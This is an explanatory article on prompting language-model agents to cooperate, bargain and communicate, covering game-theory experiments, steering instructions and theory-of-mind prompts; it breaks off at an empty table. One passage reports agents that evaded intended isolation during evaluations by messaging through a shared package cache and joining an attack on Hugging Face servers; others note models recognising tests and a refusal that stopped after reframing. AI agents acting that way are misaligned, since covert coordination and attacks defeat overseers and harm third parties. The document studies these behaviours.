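# Prompting large language models to show social and communicative behaviour: methods, evidence and tests

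## What is being elicited, and what a result can show

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. Companies train these models on a very large body of human writing, then train them further to follow instructions and answer questions. Since late 2022, researchers have been putting them into social situations, where they play economic games against each other, haggle over prices, pass on rumours or act as residents of simulated towns. The researchers report that the models cooperated, settled on shared conventions, invented codes or worked out what a partner believed.

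The models produced the text in question, but an experimenter wrote most of what they had to work with, and their training data probably contained accounts of the same experiment done with people. The same transcript can therefore support a very modest conclusion or a very bold one, depending on what else the experimenter checked.

### Two models playing a game

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of a cooperation problem in game theory. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In one version, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both score more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

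To have two language models play ten rounds of this game, an experimenter writes the rules into a prompt, the text given to each model. The prompt usually opens with a system prompt, a block of standing instructions such as "You are player A. Try to score as many points as you can. Answer with one letter." The model then computes a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word, and software draws one at random according to those probabilities, a step called sampling. If the model gives "cooperate" 80% and "defect" 20%, the same prompt will produce a defection about one time in five, so a single game is weak evidence of how the model tends to play.

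A program called the harness carries the moves between the models. It sends each model its prompt, reads the two letters, adds up the points and writes the outcome into the prompts for the next round. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so it has access only to the history that the harness includes in the prompt. A model can respond in round seven to a defection in round three if the prompt lists all past rounds, but not if it shows only the last one. A model that a harness calls repeatedly, with a role, a record of past events and a set of permitted actions, is an agent. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), defines the agent as the model plus the harness.

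If both agents cooperate in all ten rounds, the system prompt may have told them to be fair, or the models may have recognised the game from its payoffs and reproduced what textbooks recommend. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* lists several reasons to distrust such a result, including that the framing of a game sways models heavily and that they may behave differently once they recognise a test. The most interesting is that an agent that pursues its goals badly may cooperate only because it has not worked out that defecting pays, which could falsely reassure an observer.

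In *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, Holtzman and Tan (2025) argue that prompting is a behavioural science, suited to systems that people trained rather than programmed. They distinguish prompt engineering, which searches for the wording that scores best, from prompt science, which varies prompts systematically to test a falsifiable claim, such as that adding "let's think step by step" improves accuracy on maths problems. Critics object that tiny changes of wording can greatly change the output. Holtzman and Tan reply that this sensitivity shows which parts of the context a model responds to. Critics also object that a researcher can search for a prompt that gives a convenient result. Holtzman and Tan reply that a model can be evaluated only in combination with a prompt and a sampling method. That seems right, but it means that the result belongs to the whole system, so anyone making a claim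 about the model has to show that the result survives a change of prompt. Holtzman and Tan are also too quick to say that models do not suffer from observer effects. In an audit reported in *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), six recent models identified the experiment 65% of the time when given only the instructions from published simulations.

### Four claims and the evidence for each

The most modest conclusion from the ten rounds is that these models cooperate under this prompt, in this setting. This is a claim about elicited behaviour. To support it, a researcher needs to report the exact wording, the model version and the sampling settings, and to run the game often enough to state a rate. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that changes as slight as word order or a comma can alter the output, so the claim covers only the wordings the researcher tried.

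A bolder claim is that the models cooperate without anyone asking them to. The danger is a steering instruction, a line in the prompt that asks for the behaviour the experiment then reports. *The PIMMUR Principles* re-examines a simulation by Liu and colleagues (2024) of how agents come to believe fake news. The original prompt mentioned that humans often show confirmation bias, the habit of favouring whatever fits existing beliefs, and added, "you should demonstrate a similar tendency". In its rerun without that passage, the share of agents who believed the fake story fell from 56% to 33%. The passage therefore did not create the whole effect, but the original run could not show how much of it came from the instruction. To support a claim about unprompted behaviour, a researcher has to remove such lines, try several neutral wordings and check whether the models recognise the experiment.

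Another possible claim is that the cooperation arises from the interaction. Each model might cooperate with anyone, even a script that moves at random, in which case ten rounds of mutual cooperation would only reflect each model's separate habit. Researchers can test this by running each agent alone, or against a partner whose moves ignore everything the agent does, and seeing whether the pattern goes away. Some supposedly multi-agent studies can't support the claim because they contain no interaction. In certain experiments on herd behaviour, for example, one model reads in its prompt that ten others chose A, but those others don't exist. The naming-game studies that van Duijn and colleagues describe have a stronger design, in which pairs of agents repeatedly try to settle on the same name for something. Whole groups developed a marked bias towards certain names, although the individual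 agents appeared to have none.

Finally, someone might use the game to show a capability, such as working out when cooperation is worthwhile. Ten rounds of cooperation are poor evidence for this, since a program that always prints the same letter would also produce them. A capability claim needs tasks with known right answers, varied and unfamiliar enough that a model couldn't get them right through a fixed habit or data leakage (the presence of the test or its result in the training data). Telling a model to think about its partner's interests prevents the test from showing that it does so unprompted, but may be the right way to find out whether it can.

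### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A capability is what a model can do under suitable conditions, whether or not it does so under a given prompt. A propensity is how often it behaves in a certain way when nothing in the prompt asks for it. *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, a call for research proposals from the Cooperative AI Foundation, draws the same distinction. For example, a model that could lie convincingly but hardly ever does has a high capability for deception and a low propensity for it, while a model that lies often and badly has the reverse.

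The two also need different arithmetic. In item response theory, the statistics behind many standardised tests, the chance that a test taker of ability θ solves an item of difficulty b is

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

and a sets how steeply the chance rises. At θ = b it is one half, and more ability always helps. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, point out that tendencies do not work this way. Offer a model the choice between $10 for certain, $30 with a probability of 50% and $500 with a probability of 1%. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5, so a very cautious model goes wrong by taking the sure thing and a reckless one goes wrong by taking the long shot. They therefore give each item a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and multiply two curves:

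P = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the tendency and A scales the peak to 1. The formula also uses a steeper slope when the limits are close together, so that the chance stays near one half at each limit. The chance is high between the limits and falls on both sides. As u goes to infinity, the formula reduces to the first one, so a capability is the special case in which a higher θ never lowers the chance.

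Romero-Alvarado and colleagues pushed the tendencies of six families of models one way or the other, and found that tendencies and capabilities together predicted behaviour better than either did alone. But a tendency pushed by a prompt is elicited behaviour, and the word propensity is better kept for what a model tends to do without that prompting. Even that varies with the situation. In *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models use dangerous tools when they have the chance, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini used them at rates of 2.2% and 7.8% under standard tests, but models with such low rates reached as much as 59.3% when the conditions changed. General capability had little to do with these rates. A propensity figure can be interpreted only alongside the range of situations in which it was measured.

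Cognitive scientists draw a related distinction, introduced in linguistics by Noam Chomsky, between competence and performance. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does on a particular occasion. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should apply this distinction carefully to machines too, citing work with infants and apes. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats in mid-air than at one in which it rests on a surface. They seem to know something that their clumsiness hides. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers never learn to speak, but that might only be because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught American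 Sign Language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the syntax. His failure is much better evidence of a missing competence than a chimpanzee's failure to speak, because the researchers had removed an obvious obstacle.

Some people object that talk of what a model "knows" assumes it has a human mind. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, avoid this assumption by defining performance as how closely behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence as the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Either can occur without the other. A model that saw the test during training may pass without competence, like a student who cheats. A competent model may also fail because the answer format is awkward, somewhat as a competent student may fail by panicking.

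Competence in this sense is close to capability. Performance differs from propensity because it assumes a standard of success, and much social behaviour has none. Whether an agent that defects in the prisoner's dilemma has failed depends on what it was meant to achieve. Some papers report a cooperation rate, which measures propensity, as if it were a test score.

### Two meanings of emergence

Researchers often describe what happens in groups of agents as emergent. In prompting experiments, the term has to mean a group-wide pattern that arises from local interactions, without central direction or an instruction to produce it. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, a survey that covers fields from physics to sociology, defines emergence by novelty, meaning that the whole has a property its parts lack, as water is wet and a single water molecule is not. That definition is too broad here because only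 a group can be polarised, so if a group split into two camps because the prompt assigned them, the split would count as emergent.

The term "emergent abilities" usually refers to abilities that small models lack and larger ones have, such as picking up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, which Holtzman and Tan call a side-effect of scaling models up. Researchers show such an ability by comparing models of different sizes, but they show a group pattern by keeping the model fixed and comparing how agents behave together and apart, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

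The best-known early case of the group kind is a simulated town of 25 agents that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. As van Duijn and colleagues recount, each agent had a persona (a described identity to adopt), and the harness kept a record of everything that happened to it, which the agent used to draw general reflections and plan its day. In the episode people remember, the agents passed one another invitations to a Valentine's Day party, and several turned up at the right time, though a few were late. The way the news spread and the agents arranged to meet may count as emergent, but the idea of the party came from a user's prompt.

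Even without such a prompt, a pattern may come from the training data rather than the interaction. Project Sid put up to 1,000 agents into the video game Minecraft, where they took up work as farmers, miners and guards and followed collectively adopted rules such as taxation. Such jobs and rules are common in human writing. Van Duijn and colleagues warn that emergence can be hard to distinguish from retrieval from the training data, and it is hard to say which of the two explains Project Sid's result.

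### Four aims

Whether a steering instruction is a mistake depends on the study's aim. *The PIMMUR Principles* distinguishes four aims. Some researchers want to know whether social behaviour arises in models by itself, so an instruction that requests it spoils their experiment, as it did in the fake news study.

Other researchers use models as stand-ins for people, changing some factor and drawing conclusions about human beings from what the simulated society does. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) describes the agents in such work as proxies for individuals whose behaviour researchers interpret at the level of the group. In these studies, the prompt may set the factor but must leave the outcome open. In a public goods game, for example, players decide how much to pay into a common pot. Making most of the agents selfish would invalidate a general study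 of how people play, but would be appropriate in a study of how selfish people play.

This aim also calls for human data, on both groups and individuals. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) reports that a Llama 4 model was a promising but incomplete substitute for people in cooperation games on networks. Agents can match the overall cooperation rate of human groups without behaving like individual humans. For example, a group in which half the members always cooperate and the rest never do has the same average as one in which everyone cooperates half the time, but a policy that works on one group might have no effect on the other.

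The third aim is engineering. Someone who needs a team of agents to work together may instruct them to cooperate, and it doesn't matter whether they would have done so anyway. Liu and colleagues' passage about confirmation bias would be unobjectionable if someone needed biased agents, for example to test a fact-checking service. The engineer has to show that the instruction works reliably, including when a partner takes advantage of it. The Cooperative AI Foundation notes that an agent that always cooperates in prisoner's dilemmas is exploitable, and that hardly anyone would deploy it.

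The remaining aim is to describe how groups of AI agents behave, whatever their prompts say. The instructions are then part of what the researcher is studying and can stay in, provided that the paper prints them and does not present the result as what the models would do without them.

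## Eliciting cooperation with roles, stated dispositions and open channels

To get language models to cooperate, compete or bargain, an experimenter can assign them complementary roles, such as one agent that gives instructions and another that carries them out. This suits engineering, and also bargaining, where a buyer and a seller need different goals from the start. The experimenter can also hide each side's priorities to test whether the other works them out. Another option is to describe a character, such as a ruthless trader, but leave its moves in a game open, which suits a study of how a trait changes behaviour. A third is to give the agents somewhere to leave messages and say nothing about cooperating. An experimenter who wants to claim that models cooperate without being asked should use this last method, although a stray line elsewhere in the prompt can still undermine the claim.

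### Assigned roles

In *CAMEL* (2023), Li, Hammoud and colleagues had two copies of GPT-3.5 complete a task by talking to each other, with no human involved after the start. A person supplies a rough idea, such as a trading bot for the stock market, and two roles, such as a stock trader and a Python programmer. A model then makes the idea more specific, such as a bot that trades on the mood of social media posts. The trader (the "user") gives instructions and the programmer (the "assistant") answers with solutions. In this method, called inception prompting, the initial prompts are written before the conversation begins, and from then on each agent's messages serve as the other's prompts.

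Most of the wording is there to stop something that had gone wrong in trials:

| Part of the prompt | What it does or prevents |
|---|---|
| "Never forget you are" a programmer "and I am" a trader | Gives the agent its role and tells it who its partner is |
| "Never flip roles! Never instruct me!" | Stops the assistant from taking over and giving orders, which the user agent would then follow |
| "We share a common interest in collaborating to successfully complete a task" | Asks for cooperation outright |
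| The assistant must decline honestly, with reasons, if it can't or shouldn't carry out an instruction | Prevents harmful, illegal or false answers |
| Each answer opens with the word "Solution" and must be specific | Prevents empty promises such as "I will do something" |
| Each answer ends with "Next request" | Keeps the conversation from stalling |
| The user gives instructions only in a fixed form, with or without an extra input | Produces tidy pairs of instruction and answer, which can later train other models |
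| The user replies with one agreed word once the task is done, and never earlier | Prevents endless rounds of "thank you" and "goodbye" |

The prompt didn't fully work. Li and colleagues still found assistants that swapped roles, repeated their instructions back or promised work and never did it. Some pairs got stuck exchanging pleasantries, and a few remarked that they were in a loop but couldn't get out of it. The harness therefore ends a conversation if the user gives no instruction for three rounds, if the assistant starts instructing, or after 40 messages. It makes sense to enforce these limits in code, because a model may not follow them if they are only in the prompt.

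Human raters preferred the pair's solution to a single answer from GPT-3.5 in 76% of votes and preferred the single answer in 10%. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the pair, because GPT-4, a stronger model, had first condensed each conversation into a final solution, while the single answer came straight from GPT-3.5. The line about a common interest also steers the agents towards cooperation, so their helpfulness is not evidence of what they would do without it.

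### Stated dispositions

A disposition prompt describes a character and leaves it to the model to decide what such a character would do. The usual test is the prisoner's dilemma. Set out as a table, the payoffs from the earlier example look like this (your points come first):

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **You defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

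Game theorists call the 5 the temptation (T), the 3 the reward (R), the 1 the punishment (P) and the 0 the sucker's payoff (S). The game is a dilemma if T > R > P > S. Repeated games normally also require 2R > T + S (here, 6 > 5), because otherwise two players could do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating steadily.

Phelps and Russell (2025), in *The machine psychology of cooperation*, used payoffs of $7, $5, $3 and $0. They opened each session with one of fifteen descriptions, three for each of five groups. The altruistic group included a "selfless philanthropist", the cooperative group a "diplomatic negotiator", the selfish group a "shrewd businessperson" and the competitive group a "ruthless equities trader". In the control group, the model was described as a helpful assistant, as a participant in a psychology experiment, or not at all. None of the descriptions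 mentioned the payoffs, so a researcher could reuse them in other games.

The characters played six rounds against a scripted partner. This partner always cooperated, always defected, or played tit for tat, which means copying the other player's previous move, with either cooperation or defection as its opening move. They also played the dictator game, in which one player decides alone how much of a sum of money to give to another. Even the philanthropist read that the aim was to earn money for oneself, because Phelps and Russell wanted nothing but the character to vary. The averages came out in roughly the order one would expect:

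| Group | Rounds in which it cooperated (prisoner's dilemma) | Share given away (dictator game) |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 67% | 44% |
| Cooperative | 62% | 38% |
| Control | 56% | 18% |
| Selfish | 41% | 5% |
| Competitive | 34% | 3% |

The results convincingly supported three of the ten hypotheses. Cooperative characters cooperated more than selfish and competitive ones. They also cooperated more with a partner who began by cooperating than with a tit-for-tat player who began by defecting. Finally, there was more cooperation in the repeated game than in the one-shot game. This is weak evidence for an effect of repetition, because the repeated game was the prisoner's dilemma and the one-shot game was the dictator game. A dictator can never earn anything by giving money away, whereas a player who cooperates may get cooperation in return, and that difference could explain the whole gap.

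Four other hypotheses had partial support and three had none. Phelps and Russell expected selfish characters to cooperate as little as possible, but they cooperated in about two rounds out of five. They expected cooperative characters to cooperate less with a constant defector than with a tit-for-tat player, but found no significant difference when the tit-for-tat player opened with a defection. They also expected three versions of GPT-3.5, all released in 2023, to behave alike. In the newest version, altruists cooperated at least 75% of the time whoever they faced, while in the older two they cooperated less with defectors. If updates to a single model can change how an "altruistic" character plays, a description that worked on one model needs testing again on the next.

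### What can distort a cooperation rate

Any sequence of moves is legal in the prisoner's dilemma, so researchers can't tell from the moves alone whether a model has misread the payoffs. Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, therefore tested the model's understanding of its prompt. Before the main experiment, in which Llama 2 played games of 100 rounds, they ran three trial games and asked it questions at every round. The questions covered the rules (such as the lowest payoff a player could get), the history (such as what player A did in round 5) and the current state (such as a player's total points).

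An early version of the prompt listed the past moves but not the totals, and Llama 2 did badly on quiz questions that required it to add them up. Once Fontana and colleagues added running totals to the prompt, the model answered those questions almost perfectly, and it answered most questions correctly at least 80% of the time. Without the quiz, someone might have mistaken the effects of bad arithmetic for a social preference. Passing the quiz doesn't prove that a model uses these facts when it chooses a move, but if a model fails, its cooperation rate isn't worth reporting.

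In the main games, Llama 2 tended not to defect first, but it became forgiving only when its opponent defected less than 30% of the time. Fontana and colleagues judged it more cooperative than people in earlier studies. According to *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026), a 2025 version of the study added Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, and Llama 3 was markedly more cooperative than humans.

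Fontana and colleagues avoided personas on the grounds that a persona pushes a model towards a fixed behaviour and hides its baseline. But a neutral prompt is hard to write. Theirs asked for the most points "in the long run", a phrase that may favour building up cooperation. The prompt in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* said "You are not expected to behave in any particular way" and called the two moves GREEN and BROWN, yet it also told each agent to maximise its own earnings. Leaving out the goal doesn't make a prompt neutral either, because the model then falls back on its training. Phelps and Russell's control group, which included the helpful assistant, responded to its partners much as the cooperative group did. Researchers can probably do no better than to try several goals, including none, and report the cooperation rate under each. Asking the model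 to predict the other player's move before it chooses also changes the prompt, so it belongs in a separate condition.

The names of the moves can also affect the measured cooperation rate. Suppose a model ignores the game and picks "green" 80% of the time. Its cooperation rate is 80% if green means cooperate and 20% if the experimenter swaps the labels. Averaging the two gives 50%, which is not misleading, but only the gap between them shows that the model was choosing a colour. Phelps and Russell randomly varied which label meant cooperation, whether the labels were colours, words or numerals, and which option came first. They also varied the partner's pronoun, the use of capitals and whether the model had to explain its choice. This gave them 450 simulated participants, each of whom played 72 games across the model versions and settings. A difference between characters had to show up despite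 this variation.

### Asking for a whole strategy

A prompt that states a disposition can also ask for a plan instead of a single move. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, were worried by evidence that models playing move by move miss simple patterns, such as an opponent who copies them. So they asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to describe a complete strategy in English, and GPT-4o turned each description into a short program. A person can read the program before it plays, and it can run for a thousand rounds without further calls to the model.

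They requested aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, 25 of each, under three styles of prompt. The default style explained the game in the language of game theory. In the "refine" style, the model also criticised its strategy and rewrote it. The "prose" style disguised the game as a real situation, such as a negotiation over trade protocols, but both models seemed to recognise the kind of situation and still wrote game-theoretic strategies. Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy for an early version of the disguise, in which academics could share or hide their findings. It stopped refusing when the researchers moved the story to commercial engineering.

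Neutral strategies were almost the same as cooperative ones, and both kinds cooperated with each other in about 99% of rounds. Willis and colleagues suggest that the models either couldn't distinguish between the two requests or favoured cooperation even when asked to be neutral.

To find out which attitude would spread, they simulated evolution in a population of twelve players. Everyone plays everyone else, and then one player, more likely a high scorer, gets a copy, which replaces a player picked at random. This repeats until all twelve have the same attitude. The average scores per round for GPT-4o under the default prompt explain much of what happened:

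| Score of | Against aggressive | Against cooperative | Against neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1.81 | 2.09 | 2.26 |
| Cooperative | 1.55 | 3.00 | 2.99 |

In a population with four of each, an aggressive player meets three other aggressive players, four cooperative ones and four neutral ones:

(3 × 1.81 + 4 × 2.09 + 4 × 2.26) / 11 ≈ 2.08

A cooperative player averages

(4 × 1.55 + 3 × 3.00 + 4 × 2.99) / 11 ≈ 2.47

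so aggression should usually die out, and it took over in only 14% of runs. With eight aggressive players and two of each other kind, the same sum gives both attitudes about 1.94. Neither has an advantage, and aggression took over in 66% of runs, almost exactly its starting share. A statement such as "GPT-4o agents evolve towards cooperation" is therefore true only of some starting populations.

Asking the models to refine their strategies made the aggressive strategies more effective, mainly because they cooperated more. Noise (a 10% chance that a move flips) generally made aggressive takeovers more common. Willis and colleagues suggest that accidental moves make deliberate defections harder to recognise and punish.

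Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, repeated the experiment with four newer models, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In balanced populations without noise, cooperation was the most common outcome for ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt, and the neutral attitude was the most common for the other two. Neutral and cooperative strategies are nearly interchangeable, so how often aggression won is more informative. It won between 2% and 27% of the time, always below its starting share of a third. Under the default prompt, aggression won 4% of the time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 2% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and its wins fell from 14% with GPT-4o to 2% with GPT-5.4 Mini. The newer models therefore kept the bias towards cooperation, at least in this game.

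Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that the provider predicts the outcome better than anything else, citing Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose populations turned aggressive in up to 77% of runs when they began two-thirds aggressive and had noise. In those conditions, Gemini 2.5 Flash ranged from 61% to 77% depending on prompt style and GPT-5.4 Mini from 52% to 66%, so the two overlap. Without noise, changing only the prompt style moved Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 12% to 59%. The paper calls its protocol identical to the original, but each provider's own model wrote the programs, whereas GPT-4o wrote all of them in the original. Zúñiga Bolívar acknowledges that this mixes up a model's attitude with its coding. Two studies cited in the paper disagree about how the providers rank. Payne and Alloui-Cros also found Gemini aggressive and OpenAI's models cooperative, but Vallinder and Hughes, using older models and a different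 game, ranked Claude first and GPT last.

### Larger groups and shared resources

Results from two-player games don't fully carry over to groups. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini for strategies in three group games where the agents could not communicate. Half the prompts asked for a collective attitude and half for a selfish one. They used four synonyms for each attitude, such as "altruistic" and "prosocial" for collective, so that the results would not depend on a single word.

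In the public goods game, each of n players keeps one point or puts it into a pot, which is doubled and shared equally. When 512 simulated users copied whichever model and attitude earned more, selfish attitudes became dominant in large groups. Groups of four achieved 65% of the possible welfare, and groups of 64 achieved 4%. Willis and colleagues think the small groups did better because some happened to consist entirely of collective agents and prospered. The incentive to contribute also shrinks as groups grow. A contributor gives up 1 point and gets back 2/n, a net loss of 0.50 points in a group of four and 0.97 in a group of 64. This design can't separate the effect of having more players from the effect of the weaker incentive.

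The differences between models also changed. GPT-5.4 Mini, the most cooperative model in Zúñiga Bolívar's study, wrote selfish strategies that brought groups close to the worst possible result in the public goods game. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did best in that game because even its selfish strategies cooperated fairly often. Results from one game are therefore a poor basis for choosing a provider for its models' cooperativeness.

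In another of their games, players share a common resource, such as a forest. Each player can harvest either half or all of an equal share of the stock. If everyone takes half, the stock recovers fully by the next round, but if everyone takes a full share, nothing is left for later rounds. Groups of four reached 91% of the possible welfare, while groups of 64 reached only 15%.

The best-known test of this kind is GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024 to measure how sustainably agents manage a shared resource. GovSim's agents decide what to do as they go along, whereas the agents in Willis and colleagues' study follow a program written in advance. Willis and colleagues mention a 2025 replication by Curvo and colleagues that also ran the experiment in different languages, and a version by Piedrahita and colleagues that lets agents punish each other. GovSim is better suited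 to studying how agents adapt, while prewritten strategies make it practical to run groups of hundreds of agents.

### Leaving a channel open

Experimenters who let agents talk need to run the same task without talk to learn what effect the talking had. In *Shall We Team Up*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2024) used this comparison to look for cooperation that arises without any instruction to cooperate, which they call spontaneous cooperation. They exclude cooperation that comes from a model's training to be agreeable, so they chose competitive situations, including two firms setting prices and a crowd escaping from an earthquake, and kept phrases such as "price war" out of the prompts.

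In the simplest situation, 24 agents each pick a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins a dollar. Tied winners get a dollar each, so if everybody picks the same number, everybody wins. GPT-4 agents chose more similar numbers after group discussion than without it. Agents prompted to cooperate all picked the same number after one round of discussion, while the choices of agents prompted to be selfish stayed much further apart. Agents given neither instruction fell in between, which suggests that the neutral prompt didn't implicitly encourage cooperation. Similar numbers are weak evidence that the agents saw the benefit of cooperating, because an agent might just repeat a number it had read in the chat. Adding numbers from people outside the game to the chat would help to distinguish copying from cooperation.

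More discussion didn't always help. Claude 3 Sonnet's choices moved closer together after one round of discussion but spread out again over the next two. Its agents discussed strategy in the abstract and rarely named a number, so some chose 66 and others 33.

Wu and colleagues didn't ask their agents to cooperate, but they did ask them to hold discussions. *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems* (Jones and Hauert, 2026) gave its agents much less instruction. Three agents read only "You are a curious and creative agent. Explore and play!", followed by the number of the current cycle and "Continue your work". They had no memory between cycles. They could send messages and write to a shared store, but the harness gradually scrambled the letters in old entries and deleted them after about 16 cycles, so information lasted only if the agents rewrote it in time.

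Over 100 cycles, the agents divided up roles, agreed on ways of working and developed invented worlds, with names that lasted far longer than any single entry. This happened in all ten main runs, which used mixtures of Claude, Kimi and Gemini models. However, the seemingly bare prompt included a tool description that invited agents to "Discover agents you can collaborate with". When the opening line didn't tell them to do something, agents tended to look around, find nothing and stop, while "Research create play!" tended to produce project management. Jones and Hauert also point out that they had no run without decay, so they can't say whether the decay caused any of this.

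In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) went further and never told their agents that anyone else existed. Each of four agents had a short arithmetic task and access to a shared store, which the prompt described as part of the agent's own workspace. Two of the tasks were halves of one problem. In one run, an agent had to add the digits of 861298, which gives 34, and multiply the result by a number it didn't have. Another agent had to add the digits of 659838, which gives 39, and multiply that by the first agent's 34. Each saved its own half in the store, looked again, found the other half and submitted the right answer, 1326.

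With a shared store, both agents in the pair got the answer in 49 of 50 runs, and in 47 of 50 in a second version of the experiment that another researcher built from a written protocol. When each agent had a private store instead, no pair succeeded. This is strong evidence that the shared store made the difference.

But much of this effect depended on an ordinary instruction in the prompt to "check your workspace again before submitting". In both versions of the experiment, GPT-6 Astra's agents read each other's entries in all 50 runs with that instruction, but in only one run after the researchers removed it. Without it, they looked at the store only once, before the partner had written anything. The instruction doesn't mention cooperation, so someone searching for steering instructions could easily miss it.

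It's also debatable whether these agents cooperated. Entries were unsigned, so an agent could have mistaken its partner's number for one it had saved earlier itself. Abrahamsson and colleagues say that they measured information passing from one agent to another, and that future work should distinguish this from an intention to communicate.

### When communication helps

The question became pressing in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart during evaluations discovered that they could leave each other messages in a shared package cache. About 1,200 agents used it, and about 700 took part in an attack on the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026) followed up with a controlled test of 13 models in *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*.

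Five agents, all copies of one model, each try to predict the outputs of eight hidden mathematical functions. Each agent can test a function on only a few inputs (eight in the main comparison), so it would benefit from seeing the others' results. In one condition, the agents work alone. In the other, the prompt adds that a shared message board is available, without mentioning who else is there or suggesting that anyone use it. Perfect predictions score 1, and always guessing the average scores about 0.5.

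Only three models gained much from the board. Google's Gemini 4 Argon rose from 0.63 to 0.94, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra gained about 0.11 and 0.10. The number of messages doesn't explain the difference, since Astra posted more per run (about 35) than Argon (about 29). In the runs that Eichhorn and colleagues examined closely, Astra's agents used up most of their tests before comparing results, whereas Argon's agreed in advance who would test what. One Argon agent asked the others to "please HOLD your queries" until it had found out which inputs mattered.

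For the other ten models, the board made little or no difference. Anthropic's Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna never posted. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 posted about five messages per run, but these were mostly final reports after the work was done. When the researchers gave its agents 16 or 32 tests per function, no other agent read any of those reports. Here too, models from the same company behaved very differently. Among OpenAI's models, the stronger a model was on its own, the more it posted. But Argon posted about six times as much as Fable, although it was only slightly better alone.

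Communication also helped Sol and Astra most in the middle of the range, with eight or sixteen tests per function. They needed little help with 32 tests and a lot with four, but with four their messages were often vague requests for advice, and they seldom noticed that they were working on the same functions. Sharing problems kept agents communicating. With sixteen tests, Sol's agents posted about 32 messages per run after first reading another agent's message if they had all eight functions in common, but only about 8 if they had none in common.

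Telling agents to communicate doesn't guarantee a benefit. Eichhorn and colleagues cite CooperBench, a test in which agents must coordinate changes to computer code, where telling them to communicate didn't reliably improve results. They also cite work by Park and colleagues in which agents told to share their findings outperformed agents working separately. The task used by Eichhorn and colleagues isn't a social dilemma, because agents give up nothing by posting and none loses when another does well, so an agent that shares its test results there might still defect in the prisoner's dilemma.

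In a final experiment, the researchers removed the board and left a single note from a fictitious "Agent 006", asking for data, in a shared folder that the prompt didn't mention. Sol and Astra replied with messages in every run in which tests were scarce. Luna never replied, although 149 of its 150 agents found the note. When the folder was empty, no model tried to make contact. Some Fable agents decided that the request was irrelevant or might not be trustworthy. Ignoring an unexplained request from a stranger may be what the people running the agent would want, but a researcher who counts only messages would score it as a failure to cooperate.

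## Asking a model to consider the other party's viewpoint

Experimenters can add a step of social reasoning to a prompt, such as asking the model what its partner knows or will do next. These prompts often raise scores, sometimes by a lot. It is harder to tell whether the model could already make the inference and only needed prompting to use it, or whether the experimenter wrote the inference into the prompt.

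### Keeping only what a character knows

Psychologists call the ability to represent what another party believes, wants or knows theory of mind. They often test it with false-belief stories, in which something changes while a character is away. Jeon and Lee (2026), in *PICTURE*, give an example. Liam, Jackson and Owen enter a front yard, where there is a radish in a crate. Liam leaves, and Owen moves the radish to a bottle. Where will Liam look for it? The answer is the crate, but language models have often answered "bottle", because that is where the radish is. (Such stories are common online, so a right answer doesn't prove much either.)

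*Think Twice* (Wilf, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduced SimToM, a method that splits the question into two prompts. It draws on simulation theory, the idea that people understand others by first imagining themselves in the other's position. The first prompt contains the whole story and asks which events Liam knows about. A correct output keeps the three arrivals, the radish in the crate and Liam's departure, and leaves out Owen moving the radish. The second prompt contains only the sentences that were kept, tells the model "You are Liam" and asks where he will look. The answer options still include the bottle, but the shortened story no longer connects it with the radish.

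Wilf and colleagues tested SimToM on ToMi, whose stories use templates like the one above, and BigToM, whose stories are more natural. These are the percentages of false-belief questions that each model got right when it answered directly, when it reasoned step by step first (chain of thought), and when it used SimToM. Guessing would give 50%, though models sometimes declined to answer.

| Model | BigToM: direct | Step by step | SimToM | ToMi: direct | Step by step | SimToM |
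|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
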